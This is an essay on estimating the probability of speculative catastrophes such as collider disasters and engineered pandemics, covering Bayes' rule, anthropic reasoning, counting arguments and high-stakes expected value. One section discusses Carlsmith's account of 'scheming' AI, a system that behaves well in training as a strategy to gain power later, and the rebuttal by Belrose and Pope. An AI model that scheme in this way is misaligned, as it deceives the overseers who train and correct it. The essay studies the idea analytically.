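# Judging the probability of speculative catastrophes, and Pascal-style arguments about them

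## What it means to give an unprecedented catastrophe a probability

A speculative catastrophe is a disaster with no precedent, so there is no frequency data and people have to judge its probability from arguments and indirect evidence. Examples include a particle collider that destroys the Earth, an engineered virus that kills everyone, and a machine intelligence that wipes out its makers. Physicists, philosophers, psychologists and risk analysts have all written about such cases, largely because even a slight chance of such great harm can seem worth a lot of effort to prevent. They disagree about whether the large number of imaginable catastrophes is evidence about any one of them, how vividness and ease of recall distort people's judgement of such risks, and what anyone should do when an argument rests on a tiny probability of an enormous harm.

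All of this assumes that an unprecedented catastrophe can sensibly be given a probability, which is not obvious. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that some people feared it might create a black hole. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. With a new kind of machine, there is nothing to count before it starts, and if it destroyed the Earth, nobody would be left to count afterwards.

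ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, identifies three obstacles to robust estimates in this area. Some events are so rare that they have left little evidence. Some developments are entirely new, so researchers fall back on expert judgement. Some scenarios involve several risks that make one another worse. The collider is a fairly clear example of a new development, because it is a single machine with a single start date and there is no record of past cases to consult.

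### Credence and Bayes' rule

The probability of an unprecedented catastrophe has to be a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, treats the probability of a risk as the best current subjective estimate. His example is the first test of an atomic bomb. Beforehand there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, yet Bostrom counts the test as a risk to humanity at the time. That makes sense because the people who had to decide in 1945 could use only what was known then.

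Someone with a credence of one in a million in the end of the world finds it exactly as likely as drawing the single marked ball from an urn of a million. This comparison with a known chance works better than the textbook method, which infers a person's credence from the odds at which they would take either side of a bet. Betting odds fail here because, as Bostrom remarks, only a fool would bet on human extinction when there is no chance of collecting.

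The urn comparison explains what the number means but doesn't show that it is the right number. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) distinguishes a person's actual credences, which a bad mood might change, from evidential probabilities, the degree to which a given body of evidence supports a claim. The probability we *should* give to a collider catastrophe is an evidential probability. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always determines a single probability, and where the evidence is thin, two careful people could well reach very different figures without either making a mistake.

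They should still agree on how to move when evidence comes in. A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule gives the credence they should hold afterwards in a hypothesis H, once they have learned evidence E:

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E)

Here Pr(H) is the prior, Pr(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and Pr(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence. Thomas (2024) explains in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that, under this rule, evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that make it likely, in proportion to how likely they make it.

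Suppose the prior probability of a hypothesis is 1 in 1,000, and the evidence is ten times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The prior odds are 1 to 999. The evidence multiplies them by ten, giving odds of 10 to 999, which is a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1 in 100. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about 1 in 11. Evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't change the probability. A prior of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, which is a good reason to keep 0 for contradictions and give everything else a positive probability, however small.

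### Conceivable, possible, supported, probable

Four claims about a catastrophe are easy to confuse: that someone can conceive of it, that it is consistent with known science, that there is some evidence for it, and that it is probable. The strangelet scare at Brookhaven shows how much these claims can differ. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of an exotic kind of nuclear matter. People feared that a stable, negatively charged strangelet would convert the ordinary matter it touched, and that this would continue until it had consumed the Earth.

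A scenario is conceivable if its description contains no contradiction, and no later discovery can change that. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) concluded that the RHIC collider was safe beyond reasonable doubt, but admitted that one can always invent an ad hoc hypothesis to defeat a safety argument. In their example, strangelets are stable only up to masses just below the Earth's. Every star could then contain a strange core of about that mass without anyone easily detecting it, so the fact that stars still shine would not show that the collider was safe. They argued that this would require nature's parameters to fall within a very narrow range, and that the prior probability of such a coincidence is tiny. The invented hypothesis therefore defeats a proof of safety but gives little reason to raise a low probability of disaster.

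Consistency with known science is a stricter standard for calling something possible, though often a weaker one than people assume. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the strangelet scare began when the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm worries about black holes. He dismissed the black holes but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of the collider producing strangelets. He also called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety still spread through the media. Wilczek did not contradict himself, because producing a strangelet and losing the planet to it are different events, and even a respectable possibility can have a very low probability.

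What counts as possible also depends on current theory, which changes. A burning atmosphere was once an open question and was later ruled out. New theory can also reopen a possibility. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions for why accelerators of the period could not make black holes. Setting aside far-fetched possibilities and keeping only "live" ones still requires a judgment about probability. Greaves, discussing the far-fetched case of a quantum fluctuation that restores humanity after its extinction, points out that the line between bare and live possibilities must depend on how large the probabilities are. Calling a catastrophe "a real possibility" is therefore already a claim about its probability, though it gives no number.

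Evidence supports a scenario, in the Bayesian sense, if it is more likely when the scenario is true than when it is false. Such evidence raises the scenario's probability but may still leave it low. An update from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 takes fairly good evidence, and the claim is still 99% likely to be false. Evidence can also lower the probability of a scenario that remains just as easy to imagine. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found that data from RHIC, an older collider, had strengthened the arguments against strangelet production at the Large Hadron Collider.

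A credence settles only whether a catastrophe is probable, not whether it is conceivable. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reproduces a sentence from the time of the RHIC scare that separates these judgements unusually well. According to it, strangelets could conceivably exist, are unlikely to form reasonably stable lumps, and are "exceedingly unlikely" to be created at RHIC. It also states that theory strongly favours a positive charge, which would be harmless, but that if everything went the wrong way there "just might be a problem".

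Much of the public argument over colliders mixed up these grades. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) examined black holes, strangelets and a collapse of the vacuum to a lower energy state, and judged all of them "firmly excluded by compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws". That is a claim about consistency with known science. A critic who replies that physicists have been wrong before gives a reason for some credence that the laws, or the reasoning from them, are mistaken, but does not show that the laws permit a disaster or that one is likely. That credence has to be estimated separately, and the word "excluded" does not make it zero.

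### Existential catastrophe and expected value

Most of the argument is about existential catastrophes. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A conventional world war does not qualify because humanity could recover. A global tyranny that could never be overthrown might qualify even if humanity survived.

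"Existential" describes how bad an event would be and "speculative" describes the evidence about it, so neither implies the other. A very large asteroid impact could end the human species, but it is hardly speculative, because scientists can estimate how often such impacts happen from the craters left by smaller ones.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, and no effect otherwise, has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. Counting future generations would multiply that figure by an amount that depends, Bostrom says, on whether and how steeply one discounts benefits far in the future. He puts the chance of an existential disaster far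 higher than 1%, but holds that even 1% would merit very serious attention given the stakes. The same multiplication underlies Pascal's wager, where the stake is infinite, and Pascal's mugging, where a stranger names a stake as large as he needs.

Using expected value also fixes a problem with the definition of existential catastrophe. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 1% chance of ever falling. If humanity's "potential" means the best future still possible, the takeover hasn't reduced it, because that future remains possible. Greaves thinks this is clearly wrong. She favours something close to defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which would include the takeover. She deliberately leaves the size of that fraction vague, and either 50% or 90% would do.

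### What survivors can learn from having survived

People learned to handle fires, floods and epidemics by going through many of them. Bostrom observes that trial and error is useless against an existential catastrophe, because nobody is left to learn from the error. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, also point out that every observer will find that their own species has survived so far, whether extinction is common in the universe or almost unheard of.

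Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that history makes the world look safer than it is. In their small model, a huge volcanic eruption has a probability of 0.5 in some past period, and humanity has a 0.1 chance of surviving it. Among histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), which is 1 in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high, and the gap grows with the deadliness of the eruption. They say that estimates from the historical record deserve no confidence at all for events that nobody could survive.

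Thomas accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion drawn from it. Survivors should expect to find a rate of 1 in 11 if they already know that the true chance is 0.5, but real survivors know the record and want to infer the chance. Suppose they find one eruption in the past eleven periods. If the chance per period is 0.5, the probability of exactly one eruption, and of surviving it, is about 1 in 1,900. If the chance is 1 in 11, that probability is about 1 in 26. The record therefore favours the lower chance by roughly 72 to 1. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both calculations and cancels out. Worlds with frequent deadly eruptions do produce survivors with quiet histories, but very few.

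This seems right, at least for a hazard whose rate stays constant. Long survival is still evidence even though survivors could not have seen a fatal eruption. Thomas concedes that one step is open to dispute, which is how the number of people who ever exist should affect someone's reasoning about chances. He argues that we should be able to make ordinary inferences from frequencies without settling that question first.

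A species' past survival can put an upper limit on its estimated risk of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and puts the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. A species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long if the probability were a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, and about a one-in-ten chance if it were 1 in 87,000.

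But the bound covers only natural hazards, which were present throughout that time. Humanity was equally likely to survive 200,000 years without colliders whether colliders are deadly or harmless, so by Bayes' rule that survival doesn't change the prior probability of a collider disaster. It would be evidence about colliders only if similar collisions had been happening naturally all along, as physicists have argued they do with cosmic rays.

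## What the number of conceivable catastrophes does and does not show

A collider disaster is one entry on a long list of feared catastrophes. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, complains that the list has grown much longer. The main fears used to be overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war, and now people also worry about nanobots, hostile machines and teenagers who make viruses in their bedrooms. The astrophysicist Martin Rees described about a dozen dangers, including colliders, in a 2003 book.

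People draw different conclusions from the number of conceivable catastrophes. Some think humanity must be in great danger, because there are so many ways it could perish. Others think each danger must be negligible, because it is only one of so many possibilities. Still others think the catastrophes can all be ignored, because their number only shows how inventive people are. Each of these arguments starts from something true but contains a faulty step.

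### Many ways to perish

The alarming argument runs as follows:

1. There are many different ways in which humanity could perish.
2. Each of them has some probability above zero.
3. Therefore humanity will probably perish in one of these ways, or at least the risk is high.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the probabilities in the second premise may be so small that even a great many of them come to very little. For any events A₁ to A_N,

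P(at least one of them happens) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_N)

The probability that at least one event on a list happens is no more than the sum of the events' individual probabilities, however the events are related. The sum counts each possible future once for every listed event that happens in it, so it can be too high but never too low. A thousand scenarios at one in a million each therefore add at most 0.1% to the total risk. A single scenario at 5% carries at least fifty times the combined risk of those thousand. Even an endless list can carry little risk. If the first scenario has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each later one is half as likely as the one before, the total never exceeds 1 in 500.

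With larger probabilities, the bound stops being informative and the relations between the scenarios start to matter. Suppose there are a hundred scenarios, each with a 1% probability. The chance that at least one happens is 100% if no two can happen together, about 63% if they are independent, and 1% if they all depend on the same trigger and happen together or not at all.

The length of a list of catastrophes also depends on how finely it divides them. Someone can turn one engineered pandemic scenario into ten by specifying who releases the virus and in which city. The ten scenarios together are no more likely than the original one, although people who judge the parts separately tend to give a higher total probability.

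One version of the argument is valid. If each of N independent scenarios has a probability of at least p, the chance that at least one occurs is at least 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a thousand scenarios and a minimum probability of 1 in 1,000, that is about 63%. But the result depends on that minimum, which is easy to assume without noticing. Someone who feels uneasy about writing "one in a billion" may write "one in a thousand" to be safe. Doing that once does little harm, but doing it for every entry on a long list produces a high estimate of total risk from caution alone.

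The bound covers only the scenarios on the list. The total risk of catastrophe also includes scenarios that nobody has thought of, so a low sum for the known dangers does not show that the total is low.

### Many rivals

The reassuring argument starts from the same long list:

1. There are N scenarios, and at most one of them can come true.
2. Therefore their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the average is at most 1/N.
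3. N is very large.
4. Therefore any particular scenario has a negligible probability.

Complete accounts of how humanity goes extinct exclude one another, as the first premise requires, because extinction can happen only once, but the hazards themselves mostly don't exclude one another. A nuclear war and an engineered pandemic could happen in the same decade, and one could make the other more likely. If the scenarios can happen together, their number doesn't limit their average probability, just as a thousand coins can each have a 50% chance of landing heads.

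If the scenarios really are exclusive, the average probability of a thousand of them is at most 0.1%, but any one of them could be far more probable than that. In a raffle with a thousand entrants, the average chance of winning is 0.1%, but an entrant who bought nine-tenths of the tickets has a 90% chance. Exclusivity does limit how many scenarios can be probable. At most twenty can have a probability of 5% or more, since twenty-one would add up to more than 100%. Most scenarios on a long list must therefore be improbable, and one drawn by lot would very likely be improbable too. But people seldom choose the catastrophe they are arguing about by lot. They usually have some reason for picking it, and we cannot judge how good that reason is from the number of scenarios.

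### Lively imaginations

The dismissive argument is that people can invent disasters without limit, so a longer list may mean only that more people have been inventing them. Pinker, who gives the best-known version, describes scientists and technologists as using their ingenuity to find ever more ways for the world to end, and notes that rich donors now fund institutes that look for new ones. He thinks stated probabilities for such events express the assessor's confidence, and are inflated because vivid scenarios come easily to mind, bad news gets more attention than good, and commentators who spread dread look serious while measured ones look complacent.

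He also thinks that long lists do harm. People have a limited capacity for worry, and a list that puts exotic scenarios beside climate change and nuclear war makes the real problems seem less urgent. Some readers will conclude that humanity is finished and stop trying. False alarms can themselves be disastrous. He cites the mythical "missile gap" that set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons used to justify the invasion of 2003.

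Critics of the book replied that Pinker had mistaken the purpose of the lists. The people who compile them are often optimists about technology, and they look for dangers in order to prevent them. The critics added that a scenario's strangeness has no bearing on whether the reasons for believing it are good. Pinker's own essay, which covers gamma-ray bursts, supervolcanoes and asteroid strikes, lends the first reply some support. He is glad that it is technically feasible to track dangerous asteroids and nudge them off course, and tracking could not start until someone had listed asteroids as a danger.

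His points about harm concern what people should talk about, and they could all be correct even if every entry on the list were quite probable. Because people can invent disasters freely, a place on the list is weak evidence that a scenario is serious, but this doesn't make any given disaster unlikely. By Bayes' rule, being listed raises the probability that a scenario is serious only if compilers are more likely to list serious scenarios than fanciful ones.

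Suppose that one conceivable scenario in a hundred is serious, and that compilers list 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the rest. A serious scenario is then four times as likely to be listed, so being listed raises the odds that a scenario is serious from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. If compilers list everything they can think of, both percentages are 100 and the probability stays at 1%. If they prefer scenarios that make a good story, being listed could even be evidence that a scenario is not serious. A list therefore becomes weaker evidence when it grows because its compilers have lowered their standards, but not necessarily when it grows because they have studied more.

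A catastrophe's presence on the list adds little evidence once someone has examined the reasons for including it. Rees's book named the strangelet as a danger, which might worry a reader who knew nothing else about strangelets, but the physicists' arguments are much better evidence, whether they support the danger or count against it. Pinker himself rejects the danger from artificial intelligence because of problems he sees in the scenario, not because the list is long. He argues that intelligence need not bring a desire for dominance, and that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful system would hardly give it control of the world without testing it.

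### The record of failed predictions

Prophets have predicted the end of the world since at least the Book of Revelation, and it has not ended. This record is a natural candidate for a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose frequencies give a starting estimate for a new one. Pinker's main example of a secular prophecy is the Y2K bug. Early programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, and by the 1990s experts feared that at midnight on 1 January 2000 computers would take the year to be 1900. The forecasts included plane crashes, reactor meltdowns and missile launches. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong when the date arrived.

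Pinker answers the objection that the repairs prevented the trouble by pointing out that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble either. This is the right kind of evidence, since it compares those who prepared with those who didn't, but it is not conclusive, and he gives no figures. A small firm that did nothing may have used commercial software that its makers had already repaired, and the countries that did least may have had the fewest old computers. The comparison is strong evidence against the apocalyptic forecasts, but weaker evidence about whether the repairs were a waste of money.

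Laplace's rule of succession is a classic formula for how much a long run of failures should lower the probability of the next predicted disaster. It assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next prediction a probability of 1/(n + 2) of coming true. After 98 failed prophecies, that is 1 in 100. This strongly undermines a prophet who claims certainty, but it hardly weakens a warning about a small chance of human extinction, since Bostrom thinks a 1 in 100 chance would merit very serious attention. Without other evidence, a record of n failures can't lower the estimate much below 1/n.

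Much also depends on which warnings go into the class. A preacher who computes a date from scripture and a chemist who measures a gas in the stratosphere may both warn of disaster, but there is little reason to expect them to be right equally often. Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. Pinker counts the ozone hole among the global problems that the world has dealt with, but a careless tally would count it as another false alarm. Other warnings give a disaster only a small chance of happening, so they aren't refuted when it doesn't. If someone correctly gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance, there is about a 37% chance that none of them happens.

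No surviving record could include a correct prediction of human extinction, and past survival is evidence only about hazards that people have already faced. The estimate also depends on the reference class. Pinker mentions that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, a different figure from the one past prophecies suggest. Neither class contains a species that could engineer viruses. The record of failed predictions is a good reason not to trust alarm as such, but a much weaker reason to reject a particular argument that few of the failed prophets had made.

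### The principle of indifference

Laplace's assumption that every success rate is equally likely applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal credence when nothing favours one over another. The rule is hard to avoid when evidence is scarce. If a traveller has forgotten which of 200 identical lockers holds her suitcase, 1 in 200 seems the only sensible credence for each. Most arguments from the number of catastrophes implicitly rely on the same rule, because we can turn a number of possibilities into a probability only by giving each possibility some definite weight.

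If every possibility gets equal probability, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Dividing the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe gives catastrophe a probability of one half. Splitting catastrophe into war, plague and hostile machines, while keeping survival as a single possibility, raises that to three quarters. Splitting survival into nine kinds of future instead, while keeping catastrophe whole, lowers it to one tenth. These changes reflect no new information about the world. Both the alarming argument, which relies on the number of ways to perish, and the reassuring one, which relies on the number of alternatives to a single way, have this flaw.

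A geometrical puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox shows that finer or more careful division doesn't always help. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord (a straight line joining two points of the circle) at random. How likely is this chord to be longer than the triangle's sides? A post on the forum LessWrong, *counting arguments in ai safety*, goes through three methods:

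- Pick the two endpoints at random on the circle. With the first endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the second has to fall on the third of the circle that lies between the other two corners, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it. The chord is long enough if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
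- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It has to lie within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, so "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to draw the chord.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and reject the principle of indifference altogether. They say coins and dice seem to confirm it only because people build them to land on each side equally often. Even a die violates the principle when it is applied to the angle at which the die comes to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. They also consider a repair by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply indifference only to the most basic variables, which explain the others. For a die, those might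 be the speed and spin of the throw rather than the die's final position. Some such restricted principle seems right, because 1 in 200 is a good answer in the locker example even though nobody built the lockers to hide suitcases evenly. But that example has an obvious division into lockers that are alike in every relevant way, and the possible ends of humanity can't be divided into identical units like that.

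### Counting the goals of a machine

The fullest recent dispute about such reasoning concerns a speculative danger from AI. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely an AI system is to be a schemer, meaning one that behaves well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. Developers train these systems with stochastic gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters in many tiny steps, each in a direction that improves its score. They can see the score, but they can't easily see which goal, if any, led to it.

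Carlsmith's counting argument starts from the variety of goals that would produce a high score. If training rewards a system for collecting gold coins, an honest system does well only if it has a fairly specific goal, namely the coins, the reward, or something very closely tied to them. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Whether it aimed to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, it would collect coins for now so that it could pursue that goal later. So there are in some sense more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers. The conclusion of the strict version of the argument is that, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

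Carlsmith puts less weight on the strict version than on a "hazy" one, because training may favour one class of system over another. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner. Suppose there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and ignore other cuisines. Spreading credence evenly over restaurants makes a Chinese dinner about 91% likely, while spreading it evenly over cuisines makes it 50% likely. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. The hazy version is that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up a schemer, so without some further account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is "not especially principled".

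Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. Of all the assignments that get those 992 right, the share that also gets at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Networks trained in this way still generalise, even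 though bad solutions are within reach. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to score almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on others. These bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

The parody defeats the strict argument. Training doesn't pick a network at random from all those that fit the examples, so the proportions among them don't give the probabilities. The parody is less effective against the hazy argument, though Belrose and Pope think it works equally well there. Before anyone had studied how large networks behave, it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously, and Belrose and Pope themselves say that researchers commonly did. The worry turned out to be mistaken, but it is not always an error to give substantial credence to something false. The discovery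 that training favours solutions which generalise also doesn't settle which goals it favours, because a schemer that kept collecting coins on new examples would count as generalising well.

Belrose and Pope also argue that "goal" is usually just a summary of how an AI system behaves, and that training rarely produces a separate component in which one goal could be swapped for another. This answers a possible objection from someone who accepts Huemer's restriction, which is that indifference applies to goals and not to behaviour because a system's goal is the basic variable that explains its behaviour. That objection would save the counting argument about scheming while letting the one about overfitting fail. How far Belrose and Pope are right about goals is an empirical question about neural networks. Belrose later defended the phrase "no evidence" in their title as a fair description of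 a negligible amount of evidence, which is easier to defend than the literal claim.

Later writers have mostly attacked the step from numbers to probabilities. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares it to the creationist argument that a working protein could never have arisen at random because very few of the possible amino acid sequences do anything useful. That argument fails because evolution doesn't pick whole sequences at random. According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, the share of "friendly" goals depends on how someone lays out the space of goals, just as Greenland's apparent size depends on the map projection (on a Mercator map it looks almost as large as Africa).

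A commenter on that post objected that the friendly share would be tiny on almost any layout that had not been rigged to favour it. The author replied that only a minute fraction of the possible DNA strands that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would produce something with legs, yet evolution has produced legs again and again. Counting possibilities cannot show how hard it is to set up a process that selects for a property, which is what matters. The author still allows that counting gives some evidence, and is sceptical of anyone who claims certainty about the motives of future systems, including optimists.

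The number of possibilities can matter when some mechanism links it to their probability. Elsewhere in his report, Carlsmith supposes that training has left a system with a goal that earns slightly less than the maximum reward, and asks which improvement lies nearest. If goals that lead to scheming are very common, there may well be one close by. A system that wants gold coins during training, for example, might need only a small change to want gold coins for ever. This is a better use of counting, because a search that moves in small steps is more likely to run into common things than rare ones. But the argument also requires each small step towards scheming to raise the score by itself, which Carlsmith regards as a serious difficulty. And early training has probably already brought the system close to the goal its developers wanted. If it has learned to collect round gold things, wanting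 gold coins is a small change too.

### Who has to justify the number

If counting doesn't supply a probability, someone has to supply one another way, and philosophers disagree about who should. The disagreement matters most when the stakes are so large that even a small probability would be enough to matter. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that it is a mistake to dismiss such cases, as people often do, just because little is at stake according to the model of the future they find most credible. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a model on which a project saves a thousand lives, and 1% in a model on which it saves a billion. The first model contributes 990 expected lives saved, and the second contributes ten million. Making the first model even more credible would change almost nothing. To show that the expected stakes are low, one has to show that the high-stakes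 model is vanishingly improbable, or that some opposite possibility cancels it out.

Chappell mainly criticizes an earlier argument by the philosopher David Thorstad about the value of preventing human extinction. Thorstad argues that if the risk of extinction is high in every century, preventing one catastrophe only delays extinction until the next one. Prevention has enormous value only if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He thinks this hypothesis is probably false. Chappell replies that judging it improbable is not enough, since even a 1% credence in it would make the expected stakes very high.

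In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) objects to how the 1% is justified. He argues that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible at the outset and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. He describes the gambit as asserting that the hypothesis deserves a nontrivial probability without answering either point. In another of his examples, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog assigns a 0.01% chance to an estimate of 10^52 future people and arrives at 10^48 expected people. Thorstad asks what justifies the 0.01%.

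Thorstad argues for this using what he calls the naming game. On the time of carols hypothesis, captors will tie up all future people and play Christmas carols to them without end. This outcome would be so dreadful that a 1% probability of it would dominate most calculations, but Thorstad says he would readily give it a probability below 10^−100. He takes the idea for the game from the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. In both cases, answering with an equally silly story about a pleasant future would not settle anything, so one has to argue about how plausible the stories are.

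Thorstad then argues more generally that there are countless strong claims about the distant future, and most are incompatible with one another, so mathematically most must have very low probabilities. Such a claim should therefore get a trivial probability by default, and anyone who wants a higher one has to argue for it. The time of perils hypothesis, in the forms that support the largest estimates, combines several strong claims: that existential risk is perhaps 10 to 20% this century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad also warns against repeating the gambit. Each use at 1% divides the probability by 100, so a dozen uses in one chain of reasoning would leave a probability of 10^−24.

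Chappell replied three days later that people can reasonably disagree about what is implausible at the outset. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions far too confident, such as the apparent assumption that humanity could not settle other star systems within two thousand years. He thinks it is unfair to treat one's own priors as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. In his view, anyone on either side who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument. He adds that refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the issue, because in practice it amounts to giving the possibility no weight.

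Chappell is right about the arithmetic. Showing that a high-stakes hypothesis is unlikely, or that the arguments for it are inconclusive, doesn't settle how much it contributes to the expected value. But the 1% doesn't follow from his arithmetic, and he doesn't claim that it does. In the same post he says that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it warranted, and that he deals with Pascal's mugging this way himself.

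Thorstad's mathematical point is also correct, but like any argument from rivals, it shows only that most strong claims about the future must be improbable, not which ones. It also depends on how finely he divides the future. The carols are a single, absurdly specific story, while "Risk will one day be much lower than it is now" covers many different futures, so it would be odd to give both the same starting probability. The hypothesis he actually lists is narrower, since it specifies how far risk falls and adds a million years of safety. It deserves a lower probability than the broad claim, and it is the one that makes the stakes so large.

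The expected value of getting through this century depends heavily on how likely we think it is that extinction risk will then fall sharply, as a rough calculation shows. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about five more centuries. If it drops by four orders of magnitude after this century, to 1 in 50,000, the expected time is about 50,000 centuries. If every century counts equally, a 1% credence in that drop adds 500 centuries to the expected value, a hundred times as much as the possibility that the risk stays at 20%. At a credence of 1 in 10,000 the two possibilities contribute about the same, and at 1 in 100,000 the drop adds only half a century. Thorstad doubts that the right credence is near 1%, and thinks it not obvious that it is even near 10^−5. People who ask for money on the basis of the 1% figure should therefore be able to explain why it isn't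 a thousand times smaller, and those who call the project worthless need to justify the smaller figure.

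## Detailed scenarios and chains of steps

The claim that extinction risk will fall becomes less probable when someone adds that it will then stay low for a million years, because more has to go right. The same holds for stories of disaster. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A happens. This is the conjunction rule. Any future that contains both events also contains A, so the two together can't be more probable than A alone. A pandemic that kills everyone is at least as probable as one that kills everyone after escaping from a particular laboratory in 2031. Each detail that a writer adds to a catastrophe can only lower its probability, though it often makes the story more convincing.

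### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether professionals follow the rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would occur that year. The geometric mean, an average less affected by a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together.

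Students in Canada did much the same with a natural disaster. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

No forecaster saw both versions, so, as the post *Conjunction Fallacy* notes, the result can't be explained by people taking the bare statement to mean a suspension without an invasion. It also means that no individual forecaster broke the rule, and the averages don't show which group was further from the truth. The people who read about Poland may have guessed too high because the story was convincing, or the others may have guessed too low because they didn't think of the most likely way for relations to break down.

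Individuals do break the rule, however. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the mistake, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to cause much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman think people naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the two together.

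They still see a use for scenarios, which can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But they warn that scenarios can badly mislead people who use them as the main way of assessing probabilities. A lawyer who adds a guess about the motive may make a case more convincing by making it more coherent, even though the guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

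### Unpacked events and missing branches

The forecasters who didn't read about Poland may have underrated a suspension of relations because its description left out the ways it could happen. Unpacking an event, which means describing it through its separate components, tends to raise its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by supposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

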